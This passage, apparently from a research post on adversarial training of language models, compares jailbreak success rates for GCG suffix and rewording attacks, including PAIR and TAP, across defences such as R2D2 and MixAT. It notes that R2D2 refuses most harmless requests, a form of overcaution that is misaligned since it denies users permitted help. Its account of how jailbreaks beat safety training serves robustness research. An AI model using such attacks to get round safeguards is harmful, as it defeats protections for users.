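|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% | none |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Reworded requests | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Altered embeddings (CAT) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Reworded requests and altered embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
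| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

The model trained on suffix attacks and the model trained on rewording attacks each remained vulnerable to the other type. Both failed on 77.5% of requests when success by any attack counted as a failure. Masked gradients can't explain why suffixes worked on the model trained on rewording, since GCG uses gradients and still succeeded 55% of the time. The simplest explanation is that each method mainly removed the failures used in training.

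Training on reworded text combined with altered embeddings worked much better than training on reworded text alone, and took little more compute. Adding GCG suffixes halved the "any attack" score again but took more than seven times the compute. The test used only 40 requests, so this improvement amounts to three requests. Training also works better when the attacks target the current model. When *MixAT* used attacks prepared in advance on the original model, the "any attack" score rose from 12.5% to 25%, and on a Llama 3 model it rose from 25% to 52.5%.

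A language model can also lower attack success by refusing more often, which an image classifier cannot do because it must always choose a class. The R2D2 model answered only a third of the harmless requests, so part of its resistance may come from refusing almost anything that looks suspicious.

For the R2D2 model, HarmBench reports success rates of 57.5% for PAIR and 76.5% for TAP, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 15.0%. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even with only 40 requests, so the two groups must have run or scored the attacks differently. A low success rate for a rewording attack may be due as much to a weak version of the attack as to a robust model.

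Other work has found similar gaps between kinds of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score or rank texts. Training on token swaps made them more robust to swaps, but did not reliably help against attacks that inserted new content, and sometimes made the models more vulnerable to them. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%, even though GCG ran for only ten steps.

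Hu and colleagues explain these failures without appealing to masking. They distinguish two errors in adversarial training: the attack may miss the worst case near a training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent the requests people actually make. They argue that existing methods handle the first error well but neglect the second, so a model that resists an elaborate suffix may still comply when a request is simply reworded or translated.

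Their remedy uses a second language model to generate varied prompts that could lead to a given harmful response, then applies continuous adversarial training to those prompts. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They prove that the training risk approaches the real-world risk as the generated prompts become more realistic. The proof assumes the worst-case loss around each prompt is known, so it doesn't cover attacks that stall before reaching it.

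False robustness may last longer in language models than it did in image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences in earlier work, but that this is unlikely to happen again because attacks on language models are so expensive to run. AI agents that write their own attacks, as in *Claudini*, may reduce the human effort, but the computation still costs money.
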